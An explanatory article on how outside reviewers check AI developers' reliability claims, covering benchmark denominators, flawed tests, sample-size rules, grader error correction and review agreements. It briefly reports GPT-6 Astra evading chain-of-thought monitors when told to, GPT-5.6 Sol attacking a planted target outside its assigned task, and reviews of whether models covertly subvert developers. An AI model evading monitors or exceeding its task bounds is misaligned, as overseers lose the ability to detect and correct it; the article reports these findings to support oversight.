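# Independent review of developers' claims about their AI models' reliability

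## What a reliability claim says and who can review it

In an independent review of an AI reliability claim, people who did not produce the claim check whether it is true and whether the evidence behind it is good enough. A reliability claim is a statement about how often an AI model is right, how often it fails, or how small the risk from it is. Developers, the companies that build the models, publish such claims in launch announcements, system cards that accompany a release, and risk reports, which present a company's case for how dangerous its models are. Customers, investors, insurers and governments act on these claims, but few of them can test a model themselves.

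### Three kinds of claim

A test score is the easiest kind of reliability claim to understand. On its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports that the model, released in November 2026, scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This evaluation (a test or set of tests that measures what a model does) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The 41.3% is specific to those projects and to the test conditions: the prompts, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scoring rules. Anthropic labels the score "high effort", a setting that affects how much work the model puts into a task.

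A failure rate in use measures how often a model fails on the requests people actually send. OpenAI's August 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives such rates for ChatGPT conversations in which the model could search the web. It shows that 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for the older model o3.

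Some test scores can be mistaken for failure rates in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factual errors on real ChatGPT conversations, but only on ones that users had already flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set should be much higher than in ordinary use. The results are useful for comparing two models, but a customer can't use them to estimate how often to expect an error.

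A judgement that a risk is low is an argument that rests partly on test results. The same system card includes one about monitoring. OpenAI runs monitors that look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. But OpenAI saw no evidence that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the evasion risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". To check that conclusion, a reviewer needs to know how hard OpenAI looked for hidden reasoning, and to judge whether finding none is a good reason to think the risk is low on harder tasks.

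### Why the developer's own figures need checking

The developer chooses the tests and the conditions. On a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic compares Fable 5.2's 49.1% at "xhigh" effort with 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. On a cybersecurity test in the same table, each company's scores come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Anthropic ran one of the robotics tests itself. It discloses all of this on the page, mostly in small notes that are easy to miss.

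Scoring rules can matter as much as the choice of test. On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, long answers tend to get more points, so OpenAI deducts points for length. Without the deduction, the older GPT-5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9, but with it Astra wins by 58.3 to 56.5. OpenAI has a sensible reason for the deduction, since padding can raise a score without making an answer more useful, and it publishes both sets of scores. But it also sells both models and chose which scores to headline, and that choice determines which model appears to be ahead.

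The developer also holds the data. Only OpenAI can draw a sample of ChatGPT conversations, and only Anthropic has the full logs of its own test runs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

A developer also has a financial interest in a good result, because it helps sell the product, and the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model is too risky to release. Two problems can arise without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. They also worry about groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves.

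Even a test that a developer runs fairly may show little about how the model performs in practice. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials reveal little about real-world performance, although organisations often rely on them to assess AI systems for high-stakes decisions.

### Who reviews, and what they can see

An internal reviewer is an employee who checks a claim but did not produce it. In principle, they can read the raw logs, rerun the test on the original machines and question the colleague who wrote the scoring code, which is more access than any outsider starts with. But they work for the company that made the claim, and outside readers cannot tell whether they reviewed it frankly or went along with the company.

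People outside the company believe external reviewers more readily, but these reviewers depend on the developer for access. That access can range from the model's answers alone to its internal workings and the company's records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

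Developers sometimes give non-profit evaluators considerable access. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced models, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the finished model and a "railfree" version, let METR read the raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies went further, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and sharing non-public information on how they used and monitored AI internally. The companies decided which of that information METR could make public.

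Academics mostly have the same access as any customer. They can publish what they like about the answers they collect, but they cannot see training data or usage records. Companies can also restrict a researcher's account, and many block the kinds of request that safety research needs, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

Government institutes can test models before release. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Being a government institute does not guarantee much access to the models, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing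 and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record shows no sign that it ran a model. An institute that doesn't run the models can vouch for the test questions but has to trust other institutes' records of the answers.

Commercial auditors see what their contract allows, which may include policies, records and staff that academics can't access. The developer pays them, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Auditors also have a stake in the debate. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece on the "giant loophole" in a White House agreement with AI companies, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. It is a good question, but she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and readers should weigh the piece with that in mind.

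### Four verdicts

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, reduces the review to three questions: what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and whether the test gives good evidence for the claim. A reviewer who works through them can reach one of four verdicts, which are that the claim is true and supported, true but not supported by the evidence offered, false, or not checkable with the access given.

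Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% is true and supported if a reviewer runs the same projects under the same conditions and gets about the same figure. If a salesman then says that "the model can do two-fifths of freelance work", that might be true, but the score does not establish it unless the projects in the index resemble freelance work in general.

OpenAI draws this distinction about a test in which it gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, outside the assigned task, as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of cases at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says Astra's result "does not establish" that it would respect every boundary in real settings, since the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises. The company expanded its discussion of such limits on September 9, six days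 after it first published the card.

Checking whether a developer's evidence supports a claim is separate from checking whether the claim is true. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced models, distinguishes the two in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In what the report calls confirmation, the reviewer repeats the developer's tests, examines the method and traces the reasoning from results to conclusion. This can expose a conclusion that goes further than the data. In a robustness assessment, the reviewer uses their own methods, which may show that the claim is true even if the developer's evidence is insufficient. A reviewer who has done only the confirmation and found the evidence insufficient should report that and leave open whether the claim is true.

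A claim can be false because of a simple mistake, even when the test is sound. On September 22, nineteen days after the release of the Astra system card, OpenAI replaced the model's HealthBench scores because it had run the evaluations with the wrong configuration.

For most outsiders, OpenAI's 4.8% error rate for ChatGPT is not checkable. A researcher with an ordinary account could ask the model ten thousand questions and still not learn the rate, because it depends on what millions of other people ask. This verdict describes the reviewer's access, not whether the claim is right. With a random sample of the conversations and the grading instructions, the same researcher could reach a different verdict.

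### How much outside review should count for

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for rigorous outside auditing. They argue that publishing more information would help but would not be enough, because some details have to stay confidential, including those that would help someone misuse a model, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Letting companies keep "checking their own homework" has a poor record in other industries. They conclude that someone independent must examine the confidential material and report a conclusion that outsiders can use, as financial auditors do with company accounts. They also argue that, without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one without bearing the cost of being careful.

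The paper's most direct evidence comes from the British and American government institutes, whose tests before release found safety problems that developers then fixed. This supports using outside reviewers, but it does not show how many failures a full system of audits would prevent, or at what cost. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, including METR.

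The Frontier Model Forum took a more reserved position in August 2025, writing that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. Its reasons are mostly practical. Internal teams know their systems best, and few outside organisations can do this work well. Without common technical standards, two assessors' results are hard to compare. Fully repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power and may expose trade secrets. Even a faithful repeat will not match exactly, because a model's answers vary from run to run. OpenAI similarly says that outside laboratories apply their own methods and that their findings supplement its internal evaluations.

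The two sides hardly disagree about whether outside review should replace internal work, since Brundage and colleagues also write that auditing complements it. They disagree about who should control the review. The Frontier Model Forum has developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments should go, based on what the developers think is most useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who can set their own measures, adjust the scope as problems emerge and examine the whole company as well as a single model. Brundage and colleagues have the better argument, because a developer that chooses which of its claims get close scrutiny has the same conflict of interest that made review necessary. The Forum's practical objections are good reasons to check fewer claims or to check them more slowly, but not to let the developer choose which ones.

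### Where review stands in late 2026

As of December 6, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord they signed in September contained four commitments but no dates. The new timetable also calls for an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

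Outside evaluators still have little access, though it is growing. Brundage and colleagues place the best existing practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every leading developer to take in independent evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with staff from four outside organisations. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot fell far short of what the company had promised. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not specify what that means in practice.

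The reviewers also face doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The methods are also lagging behind the models. When METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, it cautioned that the answer depended heavily on how it chose to treat the results.

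## Restating the claim and working out how many tests it needs

Before testing anything, a reviewer has to rewrite the published figure as a statement that a test could contradict. "Our assistant is 98% accurate" is too vague. A testable version might be, "When the 1 November release of the assistant, on default settings, answers a question picked at random from last quarter's customer questions, its first answer contains a false statement at most 2% of the time." That sentence fixes the model version, the tasks, what counts as an error, the number of attempts and the denominator of the error rate. The reviewer also needs to know how many other results the developer left out.

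Developers rarely publish all of this. If the developer won't supply a missing detail, the reviewer can work out each plausible meaning of the claim and report which ones the evidence supports.

### What the rate is divided by

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI released in November 2026, at its maximum effort setting. It sounds as if the model makes up more than half of its answers. But Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses an unusual denominator, which it sets out on the test's own page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

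$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. It is the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly, rather than answering partially or declining. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gets 59% of the other 40% wrong, or about 24% of all questions. With the same hallucination rate, a model that answered 90% correctly would get about 6% wrong.

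Ranking models by this rate can therefore mislead a customer. Suppose a cautious model gets 30% of questions right and 21% wrong, and declines the rest. Its hallucination rate is 30%. A better-informed model gets 90% right and 6% wrong, and declines 4%, so its hallucination rate is 60%. The second model's rate is twice as high, even though it gives less than a third as many wrong answers. Real results show the same pattern. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the page, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 12% of Fable's answers are wrong and its hallucination rate is about 57%, close to Astra's.

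The firm's denominator is sensible for studying whether a model recognises what it doesn't know, but anyone estimating how many wrong answers to expect needs to know what share of all answers are wrong.

The questions can change too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) described the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The next month, the firm removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer told models apart. The rise from 51% to 59% is therefore no evidence that the newer model guesses more.

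OpenAI's 4.8% error rate for ChatGPT uses yet another denominator, since it counts whole responses rather than individual claims. If a typical response made twenty factual claims, as few as 0.24% of the claims could be wrong. A developer could then truthfully advertise either figure.

### What counts as an error

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that developers long used to advertise their models. Each task gives the model a real bug report from an open-source Python project, and the model's fix counts as correct only if it passes every automated test for that task. Some of the tests are wrong, even though the scoring looks objective.

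OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one case the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which the model often failed, and the audit did not cover the benchmark's other 362 tasks. The 82 tasks found to be flawed make up about 16% of the full set.

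The automated tests also pass work that people would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed fixes written by AI models and would have rejected many that had passed the tests. The maintainers came from three of the twelve projects and covered 95 of the 500 tasks, so the share they rejected could differ elsewhere. The automated score is enough to check a claim that a model "passes the tests", but to check a claim that it "fixes bugs", a reviewer needs a sample of the fixes and someone qualified to judge them.

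### Changed test conditions

Developers have reported SWE-bench Verified scores on different numbers of tasks. According to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of trouble with its test machines. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. Epoch AI uses 484, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. A reviewer can calculate how much the missing tasks could change a score. For example, a score of 70% on 477 tasks would become 66.8% on the full set if the model failed all 23 missing tasks, and 71.4% if it solved them all.

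The scaffold usually matters more. This is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and lets it read files and run commands. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. It used a plain command-line scaffold called Terminus-2 for every model, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's own coding tool. These are the results in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*:

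| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

A reviewer who had run only the tests in the first column might have accused OpenAI of inflating GPT-5.4-mini's score by 16 points. Codex accounts for about 12 of those points. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the plain scaffold than in Anthropic's own report. CAIS also stopped the models from looking up the published fix in the project's history or on GitHub, and a reviewer could ask whether the developer did the same. Differences in set-up were also part of the 2025 dispute over OpenAI's score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

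The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this. A model that solves a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries. That figure is fair if the user can easily tell which of the three answers is right, as with code that either runs or doesn't. For a medical summary, usually only the first answer counts.

### The best of how many results

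A developer can report an accurate score and still mislead by choosing it from several. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

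To see how much an extra try can help a developer's score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap is not surprising. But if a company publishes only the higher score, even with the correct margin, readers can't tell that it had two tries. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

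The advantage grows with the number of tries. If a company enters several equally good versions, their scores will vary by chance around the same true value, and the highest will on average be above it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations too high. With the Arena's margins, that is roughly 20 points. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so their study doesn't show how much Meta gained, if anything. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

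The same thing happens when a developer picks the best of several prompts, scaffolds, graders or reruns. A reviewer should ask how many the developer tried and how it chose among them. The developer can fix the problem by testing the chosen version again and reporting the new score, whatever it is.

### What a reporting standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns many of these questions into a 28-item checklist for developers' model reports. The checklist covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents, but most of its items would suit any test. The developer should report the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, any safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. It should also compare the model with human experts or explain why it did not. If another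 AI model graded the answers, the developer should name that model and state whether anyone compared its grades with those given by people. The developer should also say what result would have changed its conclusion.

When details could help an attacker, the STREAM standard suggests that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could describe a poor test in full and still meet every item.

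In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. Seven of its items were missing from every report. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of how testers got the best performance out of the model, or the results that would have proved its conclusions wrong. Other gaps varied by company. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no intervals. The three researchers had helped to write STREAM and admit that applying it took some judgement, so they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

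They also found a case where the choice of format changed the conclusion. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score on the virology test, 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version where the model picks one right answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires the model to find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI did not ignore it, but someone who read only the report would have missed a real improvement in a potentially dangerous skill.

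Poor reporting is common well beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. One missing setting is enough to count, so this does not mean that almost nothing is repeatable. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on these scores. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

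### How many cases a low failure rate needs

Once the claim is precise, the reviewer can work out how many tests it needs. Suppose the model passes every one of n tests. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that seldom fails can get through by luck. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

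$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 tests without a failure, the reviewer can rule out failure rates above about 3%, and after 500, rates above about 0.6%. Turned round, the rule gives the number of cases that a claim requires:

| Claimed failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
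|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The usual textbook formula for a margin of error doesn't work when there are no failures, because it gives a failure rate of zero, plus or minus zero, even after only ten tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred questions.

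A model that only just meets the claim will usually fail this test. If it fails exactly once in 100,000 cases, it will average three failures in 300,000 cases and have only a 5% chance of none. Even a model that fails once in a million cases would have at least one failure about a quarter of the time. A developer that wants to prove a low rate therefore needs either a model that is much better than the claim or a much larger test.

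### The Pieces Technologies claim

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' records for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000" and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number as a percentage. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company, saying that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive.

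Under the 3/n rule, the company would have needed about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucination. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries. But a summary counts as a test only if someone competent has compared it with the patient's record. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. The company could have used software to pick out suspicious summaries and had clinicians read only those, but the claim would then depend on how many severe errors the software missed.

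The wording is also incomplete. The attorney general quotes the rate as "per 100,000", with no unit. If the unit was summaries, up to 54 in 5.4 million could contain a severe hallucination. If it was sentences, and a summary had twenty, one summary in 5,000 could contain one. "Severe" was also the company's own category. In a statement quoted by Alder in *The HIPAA Journal*, Pieces pointed out that there was no industry-wide classification of such errors. That is a fair reply to a charge of misusing a standard term, but hospitals reading the advertisement still needed the company's definition.

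The settlement did not establish the true rate. For five years, it requires Pieces either to disclose how it defines and calculates such figures or to hire an independent auditor, according to Fox in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*.

### When test questions are related

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a reviewer asks five questions about each of 100 documents. A model that misreads one document may get all five questions about it wrong, so the 500 answers contain less information than 500 answers about separate documents. Statisticians account for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between answers in the same group. With five questions per document and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, and the 500 answers are worth about 167 independent ones. If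 the model made no errors, the upper bound would rise from 0.6% to roughly 1.8%. But a reviewer can't estimate the correlation from results that contain no errors, so a cautious reviewer would count documents instead of answers and report a bound of 3%.

Asking the same question repeatedly is the extreme case. It shows how much the model's answers to that question vary, but not how well it would do on others. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. The library avoids this by resampling whole groups of related answers when it calculates a confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) instead proposes clustered standard errors, which widen the interval to account for the correlation between related answers.

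This would have mattered for Pieces as well. Summaries from the same hospital share record formats and local abbreviations. If one hospital's format caused a severe error, the software could repeat it many times there and never make it at the others. Even if 300,000 summaries from four hospitals contained no severe errors, they would be weak evidence about a fifth hospital.

### Failure rates too low to test

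Some failure rates are so low that no realistic amount of testing can demonstrate them. Engineers worked this out for aircraft software in the early 1990s. A common target for a flight-critical system was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take about 34 years.

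Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that having separate teams write their own versions of the software would not solve the problem. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one for a modest failure rate and multiply the rates. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and proving that the versions are independent would take as much testing as proving the low failure rate directly.

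Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion about a system, and then watches it run for some time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. To be much more confident than that, the observer would need good evidence from another source, such as the design. If most of the confidence depends on that evidence, it needs checking as closely as the test results.

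Unlike an aircraft maker, the developer of a popular chatbot can quickly collect millions of cases from users' requests. But failures are hard to notice because nobody checks most of the answers. Developers also replace their models often, and evidence about one version applies to the next only if the reviewer has reason to think the two fail at similar rates. A claim that a model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe can't be tested by counting failures in repeated trials, so the developer has to argue for it from other evidence.

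### A worked example with an imperfect grader

The assistant discussed earlier has a claimed error rate of at most 2%. A reviewer draws 500 customer questions at random, collects the first answer to each, and has another AI model grade them. The grader flags 18 answers as wrong, or 3.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 5.6%. Since the whole interval is above 2%, the claim appears to be false.

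But the grader makes mistakes too. Suppose that it catches 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct answers. The 1% sounds negligible, but nearly all the answers are correct, so it produces about five false flags, more than a quarter of the total. The corrected error rate is

$$\frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-flag rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-flag rate}} = \frac{3.6\% - 1\%}{90\% - 1\%} \times 100\% \approx 2.9\%$$

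This can be checked by counting. If 2.9% of the 500 answers are wrong, there are 14 or 15 errors. The grader catches about 13 of them and wrongly flags about 5 correct answers, for a total of 18 flagged answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how it follows from the grader's two error rates. Both credit Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

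Applying the same correction to the ends of the interval gives about 1.5% to 5.2%. The range now includes 2%, so the result no longer contradicts the claim, but a true rate of 4% or 5% would also fit. The reviewer should therefore not give a verdict of false or supported on this evidence.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 1% false-flag rate. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of correct answers, the corrected estimate is 1.8%, below the developer's figure. The reviewer has to measure the grader's mistakes by comparing its grades with people's on a sample of answers, and that measurement is also uncertain. Two false flags in 200 correct answers suggest a rate of 1%, but the interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. At the top of that range, false flags alone would explain all 18 flagged answers. The 1.5% to 5.2% interval would be wider if it included this uncertainty.

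A weak grader makes the estimate less certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a grader catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct answers, each percentage point of chance variation in the flagged rate shifts the estimate by more than three points. The paper also notes that reusing a grader's measured error rates on a different model assumes those rates are the same for both models. It is safer to measure them on answers from the model under review.

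In this example, the easiest next step is to have a person check the 18 flagged answers to see how many are real errors. It is harder to rule out errors in the other 482. If a person checks a random 100 of them and finds no errors, the 3/n rule still allows an error rate of up to 3%, or about 14 missed errors among the 482. To settle the question, the reviewer needs a larger sample. If the true error rate were 3%, a reviewer with a perfect grader would need about 1,400 independent answers for a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate was above 2%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With this grader, the reviewer would need about 2,300, even if its error rates were known exactly.

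## Choosing reviewers and agreeing the terms of the review

Once the reviewer knows what the claim means and how many tests are needed to check it, the reviewer and the developer have to agree the terms of the review. They should do this in writing before the reviewer sees any results. After that, both sides know which findings are awkward, and any argument about confidentiality will partly be about those findings.

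The agreement should settle who picks the reviewer, who pays, which questions are in scope and how long the work will last. It should cover the reviewer's ties to the developer, including any shares the reviewer holds. It should also state what the developer may remove from the report, whether the developer can stop publication, and whether the reviewer may tell readers that something is missing.

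### Who picks the reviewer and who pays

Developers currently usually choose their own reviewers. OpenAI chose the four organisations in its November pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each staff member sent by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for refusing someone, but a company could use the same power to exclude a person with a reputation for being difficult. A reviewing organisation can guard against this by asking for the right to publish how many people the developer refused and why.

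Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company looks for in evaluators. They need independence and expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is the easiest to check, and it matters because someone who owns shares in a developer may lose money by publishing a damaging report.

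Other ties are harder to write rules for. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and on cool-off periods, which normally stop people from moving directly between reviewer and developer. Neither would necessarily deal with a reviewer that the developer might want to buy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire said no. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's main audience in the pilot is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like an ordinary contract.

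METR and Transluce don't accept payment from the developers they assess, but Accenture, a consulting firm, does. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Companies also pay the auditors of their accounts, so payment alone doesn't disqualify a reviewer. But a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI.

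Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A single developer could then not punish a reviewer by cancelling the reviewer's fee. But the Forum's members are the developers, so together they would still control the money unless someone else ran the fund.

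### Scope and time

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has agreed an unusually clear scope with OpenAI. As Mowshowitz describes it, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that the monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A reviewer could refute the third claim with one clear case, but supporting it is much harder because the reviewer has to know how many of the models' actions were checked.

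Some people in the field doubt that reviewers are ready to give verdicts on claims like these. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, an agreement should list the questions the reviewer will investigate and should not promise a pass or fail.

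Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks. A short deadline favours the developer, because its staff already know the data, while the reviewer may spend the first week learning what the files contain. It helps to agree in advance how the reviewer can ask for more time or material. Transluce can request further access during its pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

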